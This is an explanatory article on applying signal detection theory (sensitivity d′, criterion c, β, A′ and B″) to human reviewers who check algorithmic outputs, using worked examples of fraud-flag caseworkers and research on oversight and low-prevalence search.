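# Signal detection analysis of human reviewers of algorithmic outputs

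## The review task and its four outcomes

Signal detection theory is a way of analysing how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain, such as a tone in a noisy recording or a tumour on a scan. It summarises a person's right and wrong decisions in two quantities. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the person can tell cases that contain the thing from cases that do not. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person requires before saying that the thing is present. Researchers have recently begun to apply the theory to people who accept or reject the outputs of AI systems and other algorithms. These reviewers have to detect the algorithm's mistakes.

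Reviewers of this kind are in demand. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and to disregard or override its outputs. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Assigning a reviewer does not ensure that wrong outputs are stopped, so the reviewer's performance has to be measured.

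### A caseworker and a fraud flag

Suppose a benefits office runs a program that flags claims as fraudulent. A caseworker reads the file for each flagged claim and either confirms the flag, which stops the payment, or dismisses it. Some flagged claims are fraudulent and others are honest. Something other than the caseworker's opinion, such as a later full investigation, has to determine which flags are right. With two kinds of flag and two possible decisions, there are four outcomes.

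| | Caseworker rejects the output (dismisses the flag) | Caseworker accepts the output (confirms the flag) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong output** (the claimant is honest) | Hit | Miss |
| **Right output** (the claimant cheated) | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

An honest person loses their benefit after a miss, and a cheat keeps drawing it after a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The miss rate is therefore 1 − H, and the rate of correct acceptances is 1 − F. To work out the proportion of cases in each cell of the table, we also need the error rate, which is the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong.

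From here on, the signal is a wrong output and the positive response is a rejection, so a positive c means a lean toward approval. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that audit other AI systems, uses the same coding. Staff in the benefits office would probably call the program's flag on an honest claimant a false alarm, but here the term means a caseworker's rejection of a correct flag. Textbooks call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection" because the observer correctly rejects the idea that a signal is present. In review work, the reviewer accepts the output in that case, so "correct acceptance" is a safer name. Doctors and machine-learning engineers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, not for d′. Some studies treat the condition in the case (the fraud, the tumour) as the signal instead of the algorithm's error. This changes what counts as a hit,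 so their figures need converting before anyone compares them with figures in this coding.

### Two ways to reject too little

In this example, four caseworkers each review the same 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong, an error rate of 20%. The numbers are invented but not unusual.

| Caseworker | Wrong flags dismissed (of 200) | Right flags dismissed (of 800) | Share of all flags dismissed | Accuracy |
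|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| B | 120 | 120 | 24% | 80% |
| C | 40 | 80 | 12% | 76% |
| D | 100 | 20 | 12% | 88% |

When the algorithm is mostly right, anyone who mostly agrees with it will look accurate. Caseworker A never opens a file, yet A's accuracy is 80%, the same as that of B, who saves 120 honest claimants from wrong decisions, and higher than that of C, who reads the files.

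The share of flags dismissed is no better as a guide. C and D both dismiss 12%, and a manager who watches only that number will take them for the same sort of reviewer. Yet five out of six of D's dismissals are correct, against one in three of C's. (A manager who knows the error rate, the accuracy and the share dismissed can work out the whole table from the three together. It is each figure alone that misleads.)

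Both C and D dismiss too few wrong flags, but for different reasons. C has trouble telling the files of honest and dishonest claimants apart. D can see the difference and doubts many of the wrong flags, but confirms them unless the grounds for dismissal are overwhelming.

Now suppose the manager tells both of them to dismiss flags on weaker grounds. The standard model assumes that the evidence of error varies from case to case along two bell curves of equal spread, one for right flags and one for wrong ones. If each caseworker moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves, D would catch about 167 of the 200 wrong flags, at the price of dismissing about 131 right ones. C would catch about 117 and dismiss some 330 right ones. For C the instruction is close to useless. What would help C is a better view of the cases, through training, or more time, or access to bank records. If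 wrong flags stood out to C as clearly as they do to D, C's present threshold would catch about 150 of them without losing a single extra right flag. D already has the better view, and needs different instructions or different incentives. (Whether 131 lost fraud cases is a fair price depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The experimenters lowered the accuracy of that advice from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last. The participants' accuracy also fell, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

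All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was a rejection of the advice. The 58% is therefore a hit rate. The block has no false-alarm rate because it contained no correct advice to reject. We can't tell from the hit rate alone whether participants failed to hear the errors or heard them and followed the advice anyway.

Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the advice. Their unassisted accuracy held steady across the blocks, but from the second block on their final answers were less accurate than their unassisted ones. They switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, which looks a lot like caseworker D. This is not conclusive, because their confidence in their unassisted answers also fell over the session, so the evidence may have felt weaker to them even though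 their accuracy held. Schlicker and colleagues report accuracy, not d′ and c, and describe their own interpretation as tentative. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse.

The criterion can also shift without a change in accuracy, so comparing accuracy scores alone can miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with various kinds of AI help or none. They found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity, but those who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The signal in this experiment was the theme, not an error by the AI, so the result does not directly show how readily people accept or reject AI outputs.

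In the study by Chen and colleagues, reviewers became less accurate even though they still caught almost every error. The reviewers were five language models rather than people, and they checked restaurant recommendations for planted mistakes. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, which the experimenters made more or less detailed. As the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Across all five models, the hit rate never dropped below 99%. Someone who saw only the susceptible model's accuracy might have tried to improve its error detection, which was already nearly perfect.

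### From radar to alarms

The theory has roots in engineering and psychology. Radar engineers in the mid-twentieth century needed to describe how well a receiver could separate an echo from noise, apart from how readily the operator reported a target. Psychologists had an older version of this problem. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that the sensation a stimulus produces varies randomly from one occasion to the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. On this view, an observer can be wrong without guessing, because the misleading sensation was real but fell on the wrong side of the observer's line between the two answers. The observer chooses where to draw that line, and instructions or rewards can shift it. Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the idea to yes-or-no detection in 1954, and David Green and Swets wrote the classic account of the theory in their 1966 book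 *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

By the 1980s the observer was often monitoring a machine that monitored something else. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied the operator on a flight deck or in a power plant control room who waits for an automatic alarm, then looks at the data and decides whether the alarm is right. They modelled operator and alarm as a single detection system with two noisy, partly correlated channels. The correlation matters because a second look adds less than one would hope where the operator and the alarm tend to err in the same situations.

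Designers usually set an alarm's threshold so that the alarm on its own gives the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that in their model this setting is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. The joint result depends heavily on how the operator uses the alarm, so they recommended tuning the alarm with the operator's workload in mind. The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. If the program starts flagging claims on weaker evidence, the caseworker gets more flags, a larger share of them wrong, and has less time for each. The caseworker's record may then get worse even though the caseworker has not changed.

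### Error detection as the core of oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, published online in *Minds and Machines* in November 2024) makes the general case for using signal detection theory to study human oversight of AI. Its starting point is that laws and ethical guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. Those risks come largely from the system's errors, which the paper defines to include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. A person who cannot reliably detect the errors can do little about the risks, so detection is central to effective oversight, and the theory offers a framework for studying what makes people better or worse at it.

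Langer and colleagues define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors. They call the criterion "response bias" and define it as the tendency to report an error given the evidence of error that one perceives. They expect factors in the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and response bias, and they give examples from the detection of unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Their paper is conceptual, and the effects it proposes still have to be tested in experiments.

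Regulators will need some way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and warned about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much. Caseworker A could pass that check. Or a tester can have overseers work with the system for a set time and record whether they detect and override the erroneous outputs. This costs far more, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, also lists detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among the possible measures. A tester who counted only overridden errors would give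 a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects everything, so the test also needs to include correct outputs and report the false-alarm rate alongside the hit rate.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader framework from the same seminar. It treats error detection as the second of three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. The first is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. The third is synergy, where the overseer stops bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. Under synergy, false alarms count against a reviewer just as misses do.

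Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues list what can go wrong at each point. Much of the list sorts easily into effects on sensitivity and effects on the criterion, although that sorting is an inference and not part of their framework. Cues that are hidden, late or scattered across several systems should lower sensitivity, as should a bad interface or too little time to look. The perceived downsides of errors and of interventions should move the criterion. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues mention as a hazard, could easily do both.

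A reviewer who notices an error may still not act on it. For intervention, the framework also requires that the overseer be able to act, which includes having the authority and the willingness, and that the action be feasible in the circumstances. A caseworker who is sure that a flag is wrong may still confirm it if dismissing it takes a supervisor's signature and an hour of paperwork. This is a miss in the office's data, and an analysis of accept and reject decisions will count it toward a lean to approval, as it would for a caseworker who was too trusting, even though the remedy here is to shorten the paperwork.

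## Computing sensitivity and criterion from accept and reject decisions

An office's records show what a reviewer decided, but not how strong the evidence looked at the time. Computing d′ and c from the decisions therefore requires a model of that evidence. The simplest is the equal-variance model, which uses only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from the records.

### The equal-variance model

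Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong, and that this evidence varies along a single scale from weak to strong. Occasionally the evidence is a number that anyone can read. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. More often the evidence is the reviewer's private impression of a file.

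The two bell curves from the benefits office example are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the one for wrong outputs has the higher mean. The reviewer rejects every output whose evidence exceeds the threshold.

The units are arbitrary, so we can set the standard deviation to 1 and put zero halfway between the two means. Since d′ is the distance between the means, right outputs have a mean of −d′/2 and wrong outputs a mean of +d′/2. The reviewer's threshold sits at c. The hit rate is the part of the wrong-output curve that lies above c, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the right-output curve that lies above it. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x, then

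H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Raising the threshold for rejecting an output lowers both the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs rejected). To reject more wrong outputs and fewer right ones, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity (d′).

In practice we know H and F and want d′ and c, so we have to run the equations backwards. The function that undoes Φ is z. Given a proportion, z finds the point on the normal curve that has that proportion of the area below it. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Excel has the function under the name NORM.S.INV, and the statistics language R has it as qnorm. Applying it to both equations gives

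z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d′, and adding the two leaves −2c. Hence

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

A reviewer who rejects wrong and right outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0 and cannot tell them apart. A negative d′ means that the reviewer rejects right outputs more often than wrong ones, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute to chance or to people mixing up the two responses. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so if a reviewer never rejects a right output, that rate needs a small correction before the formulas will work.

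When c is 0, the threshold is where the two curves cross, and the share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts equals the share of right outputs they reject. This threshold is neutral but not necessarily the best, which depends on the error rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Neither formula includes the error rate, because H describes only the wrong outputs and F only the right ones.

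### Three reviewers and one batch of outputs

Three reviewers, no relation to the caseworkers above, each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0 | −1.64 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 0.20 | 0.083 | −0.84 | −1.38 | 0.54 | 1.11 |
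| C | 20 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.007 | −0.84 | −2.47 | 1.63 | 1.66 |

Reviewer A rejects 50 of the 100 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 0.50, and 45 of the 900 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The z-scores of these rates are 0 and −1.64, so d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 and c is −(0 − 1.64)/2 = 0.82. A's threshold is 0.82 standard deviations above the midpoint, which means A is biased toward approval.

A and B each reject 95 outputs, but A's rejections include 50 errors and B's only 20, and A's d′ is three times B's. d′ is measured in standard deviations, which are hard to picture, but Stanislaw and Todorov give a way to convert it to a probability. Under the model, a reviewer shown two outputs side by side, one wrong and one right, identifies the wrong one with probability Φ(d′/√2). This is 88% for A and 65% for B, compared with 50% for guessing.

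B and C both miss 80 errors. If B lowered the threshold until c matched A's 0.82, B would catch about 29 wrong outputs instead of 20, but would also reject about 124 right ones instead of 75. If B kept the present threshold but could distinguish wrong outputs as well as A does, B would catch about 60 and still reject only 75 right ones. Most of B's misses therefore come from poor discrimination. C already discriminates about as well as A. If C lowered the threshold to A's, C would catch about 50 errors and reject about 46 right outputs, nearly matching A's results.

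C has the highest accuracy, at 91.4%, followed by A at 90.5% and B at 84.5%. C ranks above A only because A has 30 more hits but 39 more false alarms, and accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally. In many offices, a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection.

C's figures are also the least certain, because the false-alarm rate is based on only six rejections of right outputs. If C had rejected ten, C's d′ would have been about 1.4.

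### The likelihood ratio, β

Older papers usually report the reviewer's lean as β, the likelihood ratio at the reviewer's threshold. This ratio is the height of the wrong-output curve divided by the height of the right-output curve. It measures how many times more likely that amount of evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is right. β equals 1 when the threshold is where the curves cross, and values above 1 mean a lean toward approval.

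For two normal curves with the same spread, the ratio at a point x works out as e raised to the power x·d′. Putting the threshold c in place of x and taking logarithms gives

ln β = c·d′

For Reviewer A, ln β is 0.82 × 1.64, or about 1.35, so β is about 3.9. B's β is about 1.8 and C's is 15. The formula ln β = ½[z(F)² − z(H)²] gives the same figures directly from the hit and false-alarm rates.

Reviewer B leans further toward approval than A when measured by c (1.11 against 0.82), but less when measured by β (1.8 against 3.9). B's β is lower because B's two curves overlap so heavily that even well above the midpoint the evidence favours "wrong" by less than two to one. For a reviewer with a d′ of 0, β is 1 wherever the threshold is, whether the reviewer rejects 1% of outputs or 99%. The value of c would be 2.33 in the first case and −2.33 in the second, so a manager who took a β of 1 to mean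 "no bias" would be misled.

The criterion c is usually easier to interpret than β, mainly because c, unlike β, does not change with d′. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now recommend c for this reason. They add that some researchers find it more plausible that people respond to the evidence itself than that they calculate a likelihood ratio. β is still useful for calculating the best threshold, because the error rate and how serious the mistakes are determine a likelihood ratio directly.

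When d′ changes, c stays the same only if the threshold stays the same distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint can move. In the case where wrong outputs came to stand out more clearly to B, B kept rejecting the same 75 right outputs, but c would fall from 1.11 to 0.56 because the curve for wrong outputs would shift, moving the midpoint. Anyone who saw only the two values of c might conclude that B had become more willing to reject. When two reviewers differ a lot in d′, or one reviewer's d′ changes after training, it is safer to check the false-alarm rates as well before explaining a difference in c.

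### Are A′ and B″ free of assumptions?

Two normal curves of equal spread are a lot to assume about what goes on in a caseworker's head, and accept and reject decisions alone cannot test the assumption. Many researchers have therefore turned to A′ for sensitivity and B″ for the lean, in the belief that these assume nothing about the evidence. For a reviewer whose hit rate is at least as high as their false-alarm rate, the formulas are

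A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A′ is 0.5 for a reviewer who is guessing and 1 for a perfect reviewer. B″ ranges from −1 to +1, and positive values mean the reviewer leans toward approval.

A′ comes from a geometrical argument that Irwin Pollack and Donald Norman published in 1964. We can plot a reviewer as a point in a square, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. If the reviewer changed only the threshold, the point would trace the ROC curve, and the area under that curve would measure discrimination. One point isn't enough to determine the curve. But if we assume that the curve rises from the lower-left corner to the upper-right corner and never gets steeper, some regions of the square must lie below it, another must lie above it, and two triangles are in doubt. A′ is the area that is certainly below the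 curve plus half the area of the two doubtful triangles. B″ compares the areas of two triangles in the same square.

The measures have a reputation for being nonparametric because no normal distribution appears in the argument. In *Triangles in ROC space*, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited at least one of the three founding papers, and read a sample of 40. In 28 of these, the researchers had applied the measures to data, and in 25 of the 28 they justified the choice by saying that the measures were nonparametric or assumed no distribution.

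Macmillan and Creelman then showed algebraically that the claim is mistaken. If the evidence follows two logistic distributions, which look much like normal ones with slightly heavier tails, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is L = H(1 − H) / [F(1 − F)]. B″ equals (L − 1)/(L + 1), which rises with L, so ranking reviewers by B″ is the same as ranking them by L, the logistic version of β.

In 1992, Wayne Donaldson proposed a later variant, B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]. It corresponds in the same way to the position of the threshold in the logistic model, so it is related to c. A′ does not correspond to any single model. When discrimination is poor, it behaves much as if the evidence had a logistic distribution, and when discrimination is good, much as if the distribution were rectangular, meaning spread evenly over a range with sharp edges. Macmillan and Creelman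 report that measured ROC curves often fit logistic distributions but do not support rectangular ones.

The three reviewers show the family resemblances.

| Reviewer | d′ | A′ | c | B″D | β | B″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.64 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 3.9 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| C | 1.63 | 0.79 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 0.92 |

B″D ranks the reviewers in the same order as c, and B″ ranks them in the same order as β. In a paper that reports B″, a reviewer with poor discrimination will therefore look nearly neutral, as with β.

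Reviewers A and C have the same d′, with C having a higher threshold for rejecting, but C has a lower A′, which indicates worse discrimination. The results differ because each measure assumes a different set of hit and false-alarm rates that a single reviewer could produce by moving the threshold. If the normal model is right, A′ understates C's sensitivity relative to A's because C is reluctant to reject, whereas d′ overstates it if the curve implied by A′ is right. One pair of rates per reviewer is not enough to determine which curve is right.

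Macmillan and Creelman concede that a measure is compatible with more than one shape of distribution. Stretching the evidence axis unevenly changes the shapes of the two curves but not the share of each that lies above the threshold. So a researcher who uses B″ need not believe that evidence follows a logistic distribution, but must still assume that the logistic model's ranking of reviewers is right. Swets had made the general point in 1986 that every analysis of two-by-two data like these depends on a model. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, extends this point to percent correct, whose users are mostly unaware that they have adopted a theory.

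Stanislaw and Todorov cite work by Donaldson which suggests that A′ may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the two distributions are normal but differ in spread. But neither measure is stable in their own worked example, where an imaginary observer with unequal spreads rates each item from 1 to 6. The ratings can be split into "yes" and "no" at five different places. Although the observer is the same throughout, d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 depending on the split, and A′ ranges from 0.72 to 0.88. Stanislaw and Todorov conclude that researchers who care mainly about sensitivity should collect ratings or use forced choices instead of yes-or-no decisions.

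A′ also does not mean what most of its users thought, as Smith (1995) argued in *Clarification of Sensitivity Measure A*, which offered a replacement with the intended meaning. Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, found an error in Smith's calculation and published a corrected measure, A. With the code for A reproduced on the CBU statistics Wiki, Reviewer A scores 0.84 and Reviewer C 0.79, so the corrected measure still disagrees with d′.

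Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use A′ and B″D to score the explanations that recommender systems give for their suggestions, and still describe both as nonparametric. Their formula for A′ also has a sign error. When F exceeds H, the fraction, with H and F swapped, should be subtracted from ½, but they add it. With their formula, a reviewer who rejects right outputs more often than wrong ones scores above 0.5 and looks competent.

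For a review programme, d′ and c are a reasonable default because their assumptions are at least explicit. Publishing H and F beside them lets anyone who prefers another measure compute it.

### Converting results from other conventions

Many studies of AI advice count acceptance of correct advice as a hit. Their published hit rate is therefore the share of right outputs accepted, which is 1 − F in the coding used here, and their false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted, or 1 − H. Because the z of a proportion and the z of its complement differ only in sign, sensitivity (d′) is the same under both codings, while the criterion (c) changes sign.

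| Published figure (accepting correct advice is the hit) | Figure when rejecting a wrong output is the hit |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | F = 1 − published hit rate |
| False-alarm rate | H = 1 − published false-alarm rate |
| d′, A′ | Unchanged |
| c, ln β, B″, B″D | Change the sign |
| β | Take 1/β |

Under this coding, Reviewer C would have a hit rate of 894/900, or 0.993, and a false-alarm rate of 80/100, or 0.80. The z scores are 2.47 and 0.84, so d′ is still 1.63, but c changes from +1.66 to −1.66. A negative c here means a lean toward "yes, accept", the same lean that the positive c indicated before.

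Papers also differ in their formula for c. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign, so negative values mean a lean toward "no". If a paper counts acceptance as the hit and also omits the minus sign, the two reversals cancel and its c needs no conversion.

Authors sometimes switch between versions of the formula for c, even within one article. Wixted describes a person with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 as leaning toward "yes", with a c of −1. A later table omits the formula's minus sign, so a person with rates of 0.64 and 0.21, who leans toward "no", also has a negative c, −0.22. Readers can quickly check which version a table uses by recomputing c for one row from its hit and false-alarm rates.

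When the signal in a study is a condition in the case, such as a tumour, the conversion of c depends on the algorithm's output. Suppose an algorithm marks each scan "tumour" or "clear" and a radiologist makes the final decision. On scans marked "tumour", answering "tumour" accepts the output, so d′ carries over and c changes sign. On scans marked "clear", answering "tumour" rejects the output, so both figures carry over unchanged. A single c for all the scans mixes the two groups and can't be converted without separate hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of mark. Similarly, in Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, a greater readiness to report the theme is a bias toward accepting the AI's output when that output is "present" and toward rejecting it when it is "absent".

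## When a lean toward approval is a fault

Reviewers A, B and C all have a positive c, which means they lean toward approval. This lean is not in itself a fault, because nine in ten of the outputs they check are right, and a reviewer who can't tell from the evidence should usually accept. Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2008), in *Decision criteria do not shift*, point out that a biased decision rule need not be a poor one, because accuracy usually requires some bias when one kind of case is more common.

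### The optimal criterion

The best threshold depends on the error rate and on how much more harm a miss or a false alarm does than a correct decision. Suppose a reviewer has evidence of strength x that an output is wrong. If the reviewer accepts it, the expected extra harm is the probability that the output is wrong, given x, times the extra harm of a miss. If the reviewer rejects it, the expected extra harm is the probability that the output is right, given x, times the extra harm of a false alarm. Rejecting therefore does less expected harm when the odds that the output is wrong, given x, exceed the extra harm of a false alarm divided by that of a miss.

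Before the reviewer looks, the error rate alone determines those odds. The evidence then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio at x. So the reviewer should reject whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

β\* = (odds that an output is right) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the equal-variance model the likelihood ratio at x is e raised to the power x·d′. It equals β\* at the threshold

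**c\* = ln(β\*) / d′**

At a 10% error rate, the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1. If both mistakes are equally bad, β\* is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.20. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, β\* is 0.9 and its logarithm is about −0.11. Dividing the logarithm by a reviewer's d′ gives that reviewer's optimal criterion.

| Reviewer | d′ | Present c | Optimal c, equal costs | Optimal c, a miss costs ten times as much |
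|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.54 | 1.11 | 4.06 | −0.19 |
| C | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.35 | −0.06 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, A rejects too readily. At a threshold of 1.34, A would catch only 30 of the 100 wrong outputs instead of 50, but would reject 14 right ones instead of 45, so total mistakes would fall from 95 to 84. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, A approves far too readily. A should then catch about 81 wrong outputs and reject about 202 right ones. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, the total would fall from 545 to about 389.

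When misses and false alarms count equally, C is slightly too reluctant to reject, but this hardly matters, since C makes 86 mistakes and the best threshold would still produce 84. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, C's reluctance roughly doubles the weighted total of mistakes, from a possible 392 to 806.

If both kinds of error count equally, B's best threshold is about 4. B would then reject roughly one output in 70,000, because B's evidence is almost never strong enough to overturn nine-to-one odds that an output is correct. B currently makes 155 mistakes, while approving everything unread would produce 100. B's review is useful only if misses are much worse than false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, B's best threshold gives a weighted error total of about 744, compared with 900 for rejecting everything and 1,000 for approving everything.

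A c of 0 is the best threshold only when the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm equals the ratio of correct outputs to errors. At a 10% error rate, a miss has to be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and at a 1% error rate, 99 times as harmful.

The calculation can also be reversed. Dividing 9 by a reviewer's β gives how many times worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for the present threshold to be the best one. The ratio is 2.3 for A and about five for B. For C it is 0.6, so C behaves as if rejecting a right output were worse than letting a wrong one through. Managers who can't weigh the two errors in advance may still be able to say whether they would defend C's ratio.

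When an algorithm is very accurate, the reviewer's optimal criterion is far toward approval. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, A's optimal criterion is 2.79. This criterion maximizes A's accuracy, but A would catch only about 2% of the errors. Reviewing a very accurate system's outputs one by one therefore makes little sense unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

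### Searching for rare targets

The best evidence on what people actually do when errors become rare comes from visual search experiments. The target in these experiments corresponds to a wrong output, and answering "present" corresponds to rejecting it. The figures need no conversion, and a higher c means a stronger lean toward "nothing there".

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, compared searches for common and rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Targets in real screening can be rarer still. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, mammography finds three or four cancers for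 every 1,000 women screened in North America.

Miss rates alone can't show whether d′ or the criterion, c, changed. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had observers search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, a harder task that also produced false alarms. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose and false alarms fell. The criterion had shifted, while d′ had hardly changed.

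Many replications have since found the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1–30% of displays and one with targets in 40–60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). (These are standard deviations of participants' scores, not units of c, and the paper reports −1.80 because it subtracts in the opposite direction.) The difference in d′ was 0.13, and its interval included zero. The shift in c was larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence.

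The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with usable data. Still, Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to show a shift toward "absent", even at the weak end of their predicted range. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, so experience probably won't protect a reviewer from this shift.

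Feedback after every decision made the shift larger. Most of this feedback confirms that no target was present, which presumably teaches people how rare targets are. In several tasks described by Caruso and colleagues, including matching faces and spotting road hazards, rarity raised the criterion only when participants received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more and more borderline cases as members of the rare category. A reviewer who never learns how a case turned out may therefore lean toward approval less than the laboratory figures suggest.

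In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, Schwark and colleagues (2012) suggest that observers set their threshold by trying to make as many misses as false alarms. That gives a neutral criterion when half the displays contain a target and a high one when few do. Reviewer A, with 50 misses and 45 false alarms, seems to follow this rule. At A's d′ and a 10% error rate, the rule gives a c of 0.79, whatever the consequences of the mistakes, and A's c is 0.82. When Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed targets, detection of rare targets improved.

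Part of the effect comes from people stopping early or pressing the wrong key. Kunar describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which rare targets also lower a quitting threshold, so people give up sooner. Eye-tracking supports this model, because observers looking for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often never looked at the target. A caseworker who closes the file before reaching the bank statements has gathered less evidence, and telling them to dismiss flags on weaker grounds would not help much. Other misses are slips by people who have pressed "absent" many times in a row. An undo button can help people fix these slips, but in harder searches the effect persists even when they can correct themselves.

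Wolfe and colleagues also tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Slowing responses didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, placed among the ordinary searches, raised detection. False alarms rose too, as one would expect if the bursts changed c but not d′. For mammograms, though, Kunar reports that two people reading together discriminated better, and that two reading separately showed less of the usual shift in criterion. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence affected people's searches more than monetary reward did when the two conflicted.

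This suggests that improving the algorithm will probably lower reviewers' hit rate. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and A responds by catching 30% of errors instead of 50%. A has lost no skill, and the errors that slip through fall from 50 per 1,000 outputs to 7. But if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, A has moved the wrong way. The optimal criterion would then be close to 0, where A would catch about 80% of the errors but also reject about 200 correct outputs per 1,000.

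A test in which half the outputs are wrong will also overstate how well a reviewer catches errors in practice, since people reject more readily when errors are common. Kunar makes a similar complaint about cancer-detection software, which developers typically test on sets of mammograms with far more cancers than a clinic would see.

### Long watches

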